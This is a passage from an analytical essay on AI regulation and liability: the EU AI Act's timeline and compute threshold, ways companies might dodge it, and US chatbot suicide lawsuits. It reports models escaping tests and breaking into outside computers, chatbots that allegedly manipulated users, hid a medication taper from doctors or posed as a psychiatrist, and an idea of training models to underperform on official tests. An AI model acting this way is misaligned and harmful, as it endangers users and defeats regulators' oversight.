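Both the American and the European rules work best when a company makes a distinct change that it can describe and test, but AI agents often don't change in this way. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes medical agents that remember a patient's history, use specialised tools and revise their conclusions as results come in. It adds that no current medical agent is fully autonomous.

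The patch's maker might add an agent that reads each recording, consults the patient's records and drafts advice for a cardiologist. If the cardiologist dismisses several warnings about very short episodes, the agent might store a note that she finds them unhelpful and stop mentioning short episodes, even in a patient for whom they matter. The agent's advice about blood thinners could also change if the hospital replaces the drug database that the agent consults. Nobody has retrained the model in either case, so the company has no new version to test.

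Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the AI Act's definition of an AI system already covers systems that adapt after deployment, which they take to include building up memories and learning from context. It is hard to decide when such adaptation becomes a substantial modification, and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on this. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

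A developer could respond by restricting what may change. Akhtyamov proposes keeping the model's weights fixed and allowing changes only to its instructions, its use of tools and the way its tasks fit together. Each change would have to pass a test and leave a record, so a supervisor could see what had changed and reverse it. These restrictions would limit how much the agent could learn from experience. As Akhtyamov acknowledges, the proposal also fails if the agent runs on another company's model and that company alters it.

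A change control plan could include restrictions of this kind. For example, the patch's maker could promise that the agent's notes will never affect which rhythms it reports, and check this by testing the agent with thousands of different notes. But such restrictions cover only the influences the company has thought of. The more freely an agent can use new tools and information, the harder it is to list in advance what might change.

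The FDA has had little chance to test how well its plans would work. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that, as of September 2026, the agency had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. This claim is somewhat uncertain because it is a commentary site's reading of an incomplete list. In a paper prepared for discussion, the FDA acknowledged "open questions" about how to regulate such devices.

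Doctors may still be using language models at work. Some software that supports a professional's decisions is not legally a medical device, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether theirs is. A hospital could therefore use a general-purpose model that no medical regulator has assessed and that its developer can change without a plan.

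## The EU AI Act and the arrival of general-purpose models

General-purpose models have many possible uses, so a hospital may use one for something its developer never considered. This also caused difficulty for the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission originally based the law on the purpose of each system, and general-purpose models became popular while legislators were still negotiating the text. The Act is therefore a good test of the pacing problem, and it contains several provisions meant to reduce it.

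### Rules based on a system's purpose

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems into levels of risk according to their intended use, and the final Act keeps this scheme. The Commission's web page *AI Act* describes four levels. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, must meet detailed requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to disclose that they are AI. The remaining systems are subject to few or no requirements.

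The developer of a CV-sorting program knows that it will affect who gets a job, so the law can require tests for bias. But a language model can sort CVs, mark essays and write poetry. Under the 2021 proposal, its developer could have said that it intended no particular use. The duties would then have fallen mainly on the company that adapted the model for recruitment, which might have known little about how the model worked.

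When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the Council, which represents national governments, had already been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021. Its negotiating position of 6 December 2022 included provisions on it but left most of the detail for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed direct duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy preferred self-regulation, but Parliament and the Council agreed on binding rules that December.

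According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, the developer must also test it adversarially for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect the model from cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

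### Why full application will take seven years

| Date | Step | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Parliament and the Council had to agree on a text, including the new rules on general-purpose models |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | Developers needed time to prepare, and experts had to write a code of practice |
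| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | The Act gave developers a further year's grace |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Technical standards and national authorities were late |
| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | The same |

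The last two delays are the hardest to defend, because legislators had already decided what they wanted. The Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, for example, but does not specify how a maker of recruitment software should measure accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were to supply such details. A company that follows their standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

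The Commission originally asked for these standards by April 2025. By early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, only one of the seven main standards had completed its public consultation. The standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of the year and planned to skip a step for the six most delayed drafts.

The postponement came in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. According to its recitals, the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had wanted to link the new start date to the readiness of the standards, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that legislators replaced this "stop-the-clock" mechanism with fixed delays. Fixed dates seem better, because the Commission's proposal would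 have rewarded anyone who could slow the standards down. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have to decide in 2027 whether to postpone again.

The postponement also has a lasting effect because, as the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls within the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would apply to a competitor's identical product launched a month later.

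The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. So EU legislators can act within about eight months when the change is fairly narrow and a deadline is close.

### Comparing the speed of law and AI

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, provide one way to estimate how far AI advanced in the meantime. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. For each AI model, they then estimated the length of task that it completes half the time. Between 2019 and early 2025, this length doubled about every seven months for the best models. If that rate holds, the growth over any period is:

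growth = 2^(months ÷ 7)

The Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. In that time, the length of tasks that AI systems could complete doubled about 5.6 times, an almost 50-fold increase.

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to ChatGPT | 19 | 2.7 | 7 times |
| Proposal to entry into force | 39 | 5.6 | 48 times |
| Proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 9.0 | 512 times |
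| Postponement for uses such as recruitment | 16 | 2.3 | 5 times |

The last two rows extend the trend beyond the data in the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues thought progress might have sped up in 2024, in which case the values in these rows are too low.

The measure leaves out a great deal. A model that completes hour-long tasks half the time is reliable only on much shorter ones. The measure also uses tasks with clear right answers, which much office work lacks. Most importantly, it does not track harm. A CV-sorting program from 2021 could unfairly reject women even if it could not do any long task.

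Although the technology has changed 50-fold, the law does not have to change as much. A duty to test a model for serious risks makes equal sense whether the model can work alone for ten minutes or ten hours. The 2021 draft of the Act mainly lacked one category, general-purpose models, and legislators added it before they finished. The scale of the change is more worrying for the parts of the Act that depend on technical detail, such as the standards and the threshold for systemic risk.

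### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

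Legislators wanted a figure that developers could calculate in advance, without waiting for tests whose meaning experts dispute. The Act's recitals describe training computation as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capability, given the state of the art at the time. In 2023 the threshold also separated a handful of models from the rest. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the best-known model, slightly above it.

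As chips become cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, so the threshold covers models that are no longer exceptional. But better training methods also produce more capable models from fewer operations, so it excludes models that would once have needed enough operations to exceed it. The threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses while answering, although developers can now improve results considerably by letting a model work on a problem for longer.

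The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also add benchmarks, or designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

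This makes the threshold a reasonable first filter, and much easier to update than the rest of the Act. But the Commission has to find out that a smaller model is dangerous before designating it. For that it needs to be an informed authority (condition 5), and being able to change the threshold quickly doesn't help much.

### Following the letter of the Act

A company may also arrange its business so that the burdensome rules do not apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. The heaviest fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A company therefore has reason to obey the wording of the Act while avoiding as many of its obligations as possible.

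Yew and colleagues sort the strategies by what the company hopes to achieve, and draw on earlier cases from other fields.

| Aim | Possible strategy under the Act | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside the Act | Run the AI outside the EU, and have a person there turn its output into a decision about European customers | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make similar plants that the rules did not cover |
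| Qualify for an exemption | Present commercial work as scientific research, or call a model open-source while withholding what others need to use it | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
| Fall into a lighter category | Market a tool for schools as a general-purpose model, or keep its training below 10^25 operations | Chrysler designed a car so that it counted as a light truck under US environmental rules |

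These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues say that when they wrote, there was little documented avoidance of the Act and no court had interpreted it. Some of the strategies would probably fail. For example, a company might have a person approve the AI's advice and then argue that the system is not autonomous enough to count as AI, but the Act's definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. The first strategy in the table is also riskier than it looks, because a recital extends the Act to output that a foreign company intends for use in the EU.

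The school example is more convincing. Education is a high-risk area, but a developer can market a general-purpose model and mention teaching as one of many uses. If a school then uses it to mark exams, the school may have changed the system's intended purpose and taken over the provider's duties from the developer, without having the developer's understanding of the model.

Developers can also avoid the threshold. One way is to train a large model and use its answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model may perform nearly as well while staying below the threshold. The Act's recitals count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but do not mention the computation used to train the larger model. Developers could also spread training across many devices, which would make the total computation hard to measure. Yew and colleagues suggest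 that a developer could also train a model to do badly on official tests, as Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. But misleading a regulator like this would probably be unlawful, so it does not fit their definition of avoision.

A deployer might change a system's behaviour through written instructions instead of retraining, so that it can deny having made a substantial modification.

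Yew and colleagues suggest that standards could define genuine open-source release and specify how to count computation when training is spread out. They also want independent assessors to check how companies classify their own systems. These proposals seem sensible, but several depend on the standards bodies, which have been the slowest part of the process.

### How the Act can adapt

Defenders of the Act can point out that its broad duties go out of date more slowly than its technical details. The Act never mentions AI agents. Nannini and colleagues say this was deliberate, since a definition based on what a system does avoids the need for constant updates. An agent that screens job applicants and an older CV-sorting program are both high-risk because they are used to select candidates.

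The Omnibus contains a more recent example, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such output and lack reasonable safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such output. Developers will therefore have to do more as safeguards improve, even if the law is not amended.

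When a law sets broad duties, part of the pacing problem moves to the guidance on how to follow them, and a technical standard can be out of date before anyone can use it. In a report quoted by Nannini and colleagues, The Future Society, a research organisation, predicted that the technical standards for the Act "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues add that researchers published detailed lists of attacks on agents too late for the drafters of the cybersecurity standard, and that its working documents did not yet reflect them.

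For general-purpose models, a code of practice fills some of this gap. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48 reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. The code is the kind of easily revised soft law that Marchant recommends, but it is backed by binding duties and fines.

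Regulatory sandboxes also let authorities learn about AI systems before they go on sale. A company agrees a plan with a regulator, then develops or tests its system under supervision, sometimes with real users. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to run a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies. However, participation is voluntary, so the regulator will learn least about companies that want to avoid attention.

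Other laws apply in the meantime. Someone rejected for a job by an AI system in early 2027 cannot rely on the Act's high-risk duties, but EU data protection law restricts important decisions made entirely by machine, and equality law forbids discrimination whether or not software was involved. The revised Product Liability Directive covers some harm from defective software. The Commission still considers existing law insufficient, partly because opaque decisions make unfair treatment hard to detect.

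Delay can also prevent bad rules. If legislators had adopted the proposal within 18 months, they would have finished before ChatGPT appeared, probably with much weaker rules on general-purpose models, and would have had to reopen the law almost immediately. This is a good defence of the time spent negotiating, but a weaker one of the postponement in 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the high-risk duties required, but that was because the preparations were late, and legislators had not learned that the duties themselves were wrong.

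### Enforcement up to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported a few days earlier that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. That is a small team to examine the products of some of the world's richest companies. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical experts, but leaves the amount to future budgets.

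The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered developers' security, independent testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training material. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was building secure test environments for this purpose in September.

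The Commission later sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Companies can only report what they know, so a duty to report cannot fill gaps in their own knowledge.

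It is also unclear how far the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap for models in internal testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. The exclusion makes sense for a model that can harm nobody until its release, but much less for an agent that can reach the internet during a test.

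By early December the Commission had received replies from both companies but had not announced a formal investigation or imposed a fine. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open investigations that month or in January 2027. The ban on AI-generated intimate images took effect on 2 December, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that on the same day, under a separate law on digital services, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about apps that produce such images.

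## Lawsuits over chatbots and the limits of paying for harm afterwards

By December 2026 the European Commission had only begun to question AI developers about safety. Families in the United States had by then been suing developers for two years, arguing that conversations with chatbots had led their children to take their own lives. The suits test whether liability can make developers prevent such harm, which regulation has been slow to do.

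### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or characters users have designed. He talked mostly to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He became withdrawn, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. He took his own life in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the chatbot.

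This account comes from the complaint of his mother, Megan Garcia, as summarised in the *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a court assumes the complaint is true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed.

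The defendants mainly argued that the app was not a product and that the right to free speech protected its output. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She was not prepared to rule at that stage that the words a language model produces are speech.

She also accepted that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which corresponds to conditions 1 and 2. The complaint contains unusually direct evidence of foresight. In 2021 the founders, then at Google, wanted to release an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text".

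Google had also supplied technology and computing to the new company, so Conway allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for what other companies build with its model. He also thinks there is no real distinction between an app's defects and its content, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

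This is a good objection to some of Garcia's claims. If a chatbot insists that it is a real person, that is both a design choice and a statement. But a missing age check does not depend on anything the chatbot says. Goldman replies that the government cannot constitutionally require such checks online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025 when it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

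No jury will decide these questions in Garcia's case if the parties complete their settlement. In January 2026 Character and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several families' suits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expected litigation to continue for a long time. The 2025 ruling is still influential. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are examining the design of chatbots as they had already examined the design of social media.

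### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that no one had stepped in even though OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

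Many similar suits followed. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes one by a Canadian mother. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

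The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued later that month. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose. OpenAI says she used an older model that is no longer available. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that no court has ruled on the allegations. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families suing in San Francisco do not yet know whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

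State governments have sued as well. Kentucky's case against Character in January 2026 was the first by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania sued the company in May, alleging that one of its chatbots had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number. By October a group of states was negotiating a settlement with the company. Private claims also continued. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* describes a federal suit in California in August.

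### Proving a defect and its effect

A family that gets past the first stage still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Unlike a car with a faulty petrol tank, a language model has no faulty part for an expert to examine. The same model may answer a troubled user well one day and badly the next, and no maker can promise that it will never produce a harmful sentence. The claimant therefore usually has to argue that the design was defective and, in many American states, point to a reasonable alternative design. But retraining a model to avoid one kind of answer may change its other answers. An alternative design may also harm some users. For example, a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide might protect some people but leave others with nobody to talk to.

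To answer this, lawyers for Wan's parents rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The rulebook makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the limit their daughter needed.

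The comparison is good evidence that a firmer rule was possible, but weaker evidence that it would have worked, since models sometimes break their developers' rules. OpenAI can also point out that a firmer rule could block useful answers, since more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. A ban on all advice about medicines would block a great many useful answers, but a ban on helping people stop essential drugs without a doctor would block far fewer.

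Causation is often harder to prove. Wan's parents must show that she would not have stopped taking the drug without ChatGPT, and that stopping it killed her. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication. However, the complaint says the drug in her blood was at about a fifth of the lowest effective level, which makes the second claim fairly strong.

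Courts have traditionally tended to treat suicide as a superseding cause, though there are exceptions. Defendants can also point to other influences, such as the anxiety and mood disorder that Setzer's therapist had diagnosed. By contrast, according to the complaint for Habib, he had no history of mental illness and the police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

Chat records help claimants here because few other products keep a complete record of how someone used them. The New York Times reviewed Wan's chats and found that she expressed concern about her plan at least 158 times. But the chats cannot show what she would have done if the answers had been different. An expert might try to find out by running the same model on the same conversations, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model she used, from the consumer version of ChatGPT the day after she died. The claimants would need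 OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to run it.

The standard of proof can also let a developer avoid liability entirely. Suppose 100 users of a chatbot die in similar circumstances, and a better safeguard would have saved 30 of them, but nobody can tell which 30. Civil courts generally require each family to show that the defect more likely than not caused its relative's death. The probability in each case is only 30%, so all 100 families could lose, and the developer would pay nothing for 30 deaths it could have prevented.

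### Character's bankruptcy

Even a family that wins or settles may not be paid. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale.

The lawsuits were only part of the reason for Character.AI's bankruptcy. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and that it blamed legal expenses as well as the price of computing power and AI talent. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also mentions "potential litigation related liabilities".

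Character.AI estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Two years earlier, it had announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. By early December, two proposed sales totalled $44.7 million, and the attorneys general who opposed them were asking the court to delay the sale hearing (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

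The families will have to compete with Character.AI's other creditors for whatever the sales raise. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reported that the settlements with five families were neither final nor paid. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which would prevent the families from pursuing the buyer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the company plans to close the platform if no buyer will run it.

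The bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against Google, which can easily afford to pay. Conway's ruling on component makers, which Goldman criticised for its effect on the industry, may therefore matter more to victims than her ruling that the app was a product.

### How limited assets weaken precautions

When a company is judgment-proof, the obvious problem is that victims go without compensation, but the effect on precautions may be worse.

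Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $2 million would halve that chance. The precaution is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million. But a company with $100 million can lose at most that amount, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $500,000.

| | Company that can pay $1 billion | Company with $100 million |
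|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the precaution | 1% × $1 billion = $10 million | 1% × $100 million = $1 million |
| Expected payment with it | 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million | 0.5% × $100 million = $0.5 million |
| Saving | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 million | $2 million |
| Decision | Buys it | Skips it |

More generally, a company that cares only about money will buy a precaution if:

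cost < reduction in probability × the most the company can lose

Here the company needs more than $400 million at stake before the precaution pays for itself, since 0.5% of $400 million is $2 million.

The difficulty of proving a case has a similar effect. If victims could win only one case in three, even the richer company would save just $1.7 million by taking the precaution, so it would skip it too. The calculation probably exaggerates how careless real managers would be, since they also care about their reputations and their customers, but it shows how little the threat of a lawsuit encourages them to be careful.

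The economist and lawyer Mitja Kovac applied this problem to autonomous AI in *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), arguing that it undermines liability's power to deter harm. Catastrophic harm is the extreme case, because every company is judgment-proof against it. If an AI system could cause $10 trillion in damage and its developer is worth $1 trillion, the developer can pay for only a tenth of the harm, like the smaller company in the table. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts or killed the people who would have sued, the developer would pay nothing.

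### Contracts and insurance exclusions

A developer can also use contracts to reduce its potential losses. Business customers usually accept the developer's standard terms, which tend to limit the developer's liability and may require customers to cover claims arising from their use of the model. OpenAI's business terms, for example, have capped each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

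Suppose a clinic pays $50,000 a year for a model, builds an advice service on it and has to pay an injured patient $5 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the clinic can recover at most $50,000 from the developer. The patient never signed the contract and can still sue the developer directly, but then has to prove the case against a company that may say the clinic misused its model. If the patient sues only the clinic, the clinic bears most of the cost, even though it knows less about the model than the developer does and cannot retrain it. Small customers are also more likely to be unable to pay a judgment.

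The clinic's insurer may not pay, because insurers have begun to exclude such claims. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses from the data company Verisk to general business policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, in policies that protect directors and professionals.

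Insurers can handle large losses if those losses are mostly independent. Unlike a fire in one clinic, a fault in a popular model could injure patients in thousands of clinics in the same week. Insurers also have little history from which to calculate a price. Some specialists do sell cover for AI errors, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. But a policy with a limit of a few million dollars would cover little of a billion-dollar loss.

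### Strict liability and product status

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act relies on strict liability, which would help families considerably when the evidence of carelessness is inside the company. It would also give developers a reason to take precautions that no court would have thought to require. But a family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death. Strict liability also would not change the right-hand column of the table, which is already based on the assumption that the company pays whenever harm occurs.

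Courts would still have to require serious proof that the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week, over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of these people will die by suicide whatever the chatbot says. If developers had to pay whenever a user died after such a conversation, their safest course would be to make chatbots refuse to talk to people in distress.

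The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems to be products and allow people to sue their developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. This would settle nationally whether AI systems are products, one of the main disputes in Garcia. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which would partly protect customers like the clinic. It could not settle the dispute over free speech, because Congress cannot override the Constitution, and victims could still go uncompensated if a company lacked the money to pay damages.

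The main argument against stricter liability is that it slows the release of useful products. A company that releases a medical chatbot must compensate the patients it harms but cannot charge for all the good it does, such as early diagnoses that result from its free advice. It may therefore release too few products, or release them too late. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found evidence of such an effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). When liability risk rose for companies that supplied polymers for medical implants, innovation in implants fell considerably, although the suppliers' own innovation did not. AI developers also supply many smaller companies, so this finding supports Goldman's concern about component makers.

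However, older research by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate product liability costs encouraged innovation and only very high costs discouraged it. Companies sometimes respond to liability by inventing something safer. So the evidence seems to favour strict liability for developers that sell directly to the public, and more caution about applying it to suppliers that have little control over how others use their models. Neither study examined software, and a chatbot company can change its product far more cheaply than an implant maker can.

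### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts award damages for the risk of catastrophe earlier, when a system causes smaller harm that reveals the same danger. An agent that breaks out of a test and does limited damage might be such a case.

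Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of a related accident that costs $5 million. To make the developer bear the whole risk in advance, a court would have to add punitive damages to the compensation for the smaller accident:

punitive damages = $100 million ÷ 1/10 = $1 billion

A developer that expected this would have reason to reduce the larger risk before any accident happened. This is the only proposal here that extends liability to a catastrophe that has not occurred.

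Weil's proposal would be difficult to apply. A jury would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster, and experts could reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. The award above is 200 times the compensation, whereas the punitive damages in Benavides v. Tesla were less than five times the compensation. Some disasters may also happen without a smaller accident first. And a company with $100 million cannot pay $1 billion, so Weil combines his proposal with compulsory insurance.

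### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

If the company in the table had to insure itself for the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be about $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and treating the 1% as an annual risk. The company would then spend $2 million on the precaution to save $5 million in premiums. Insurance restores the incentive only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and reduce the premium accordingly, because otherwise the company pays the same premium with or without it.

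The recent exclusions suggest that requiring developers to buy this insurance would not be enough, because few insurers might offer enough coverage. A requirement could also give insurers power over which companies may operate. That power might be useful if insurers demanded good safety tests, but less so if they refused to cover small companies only because nobody had studied their products.

The insurance system for nuclear power offers a partial solution. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site carries as much private insurance as it can reasonably buy, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators share the rest, up to a total of about $16 billion, where the law caps their liability. This gives operators a reason to watch one another. Leading AI developers could form a similar pool, though they are harder to count than reactors, and even $16 billion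 would not cover a catastrophe.

A compensation fund could also pay victims without a lawsuit. Since 1988, the United States has used a tax on each dose to compensate people for certain vaccine injuries, partly because lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. A fund would help most in cases like Character's, because families could receive money even if the company had failed. Its administrators would have to decide which deaths a chatbot had caused, but they could accept less proof than a court does. But financing the fund with a levy on developers would do little to prevent harm unless the levy rose with a company's record of harm, because careful developers would otherwise pay as much as careless ones.

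### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sued under national negligence law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

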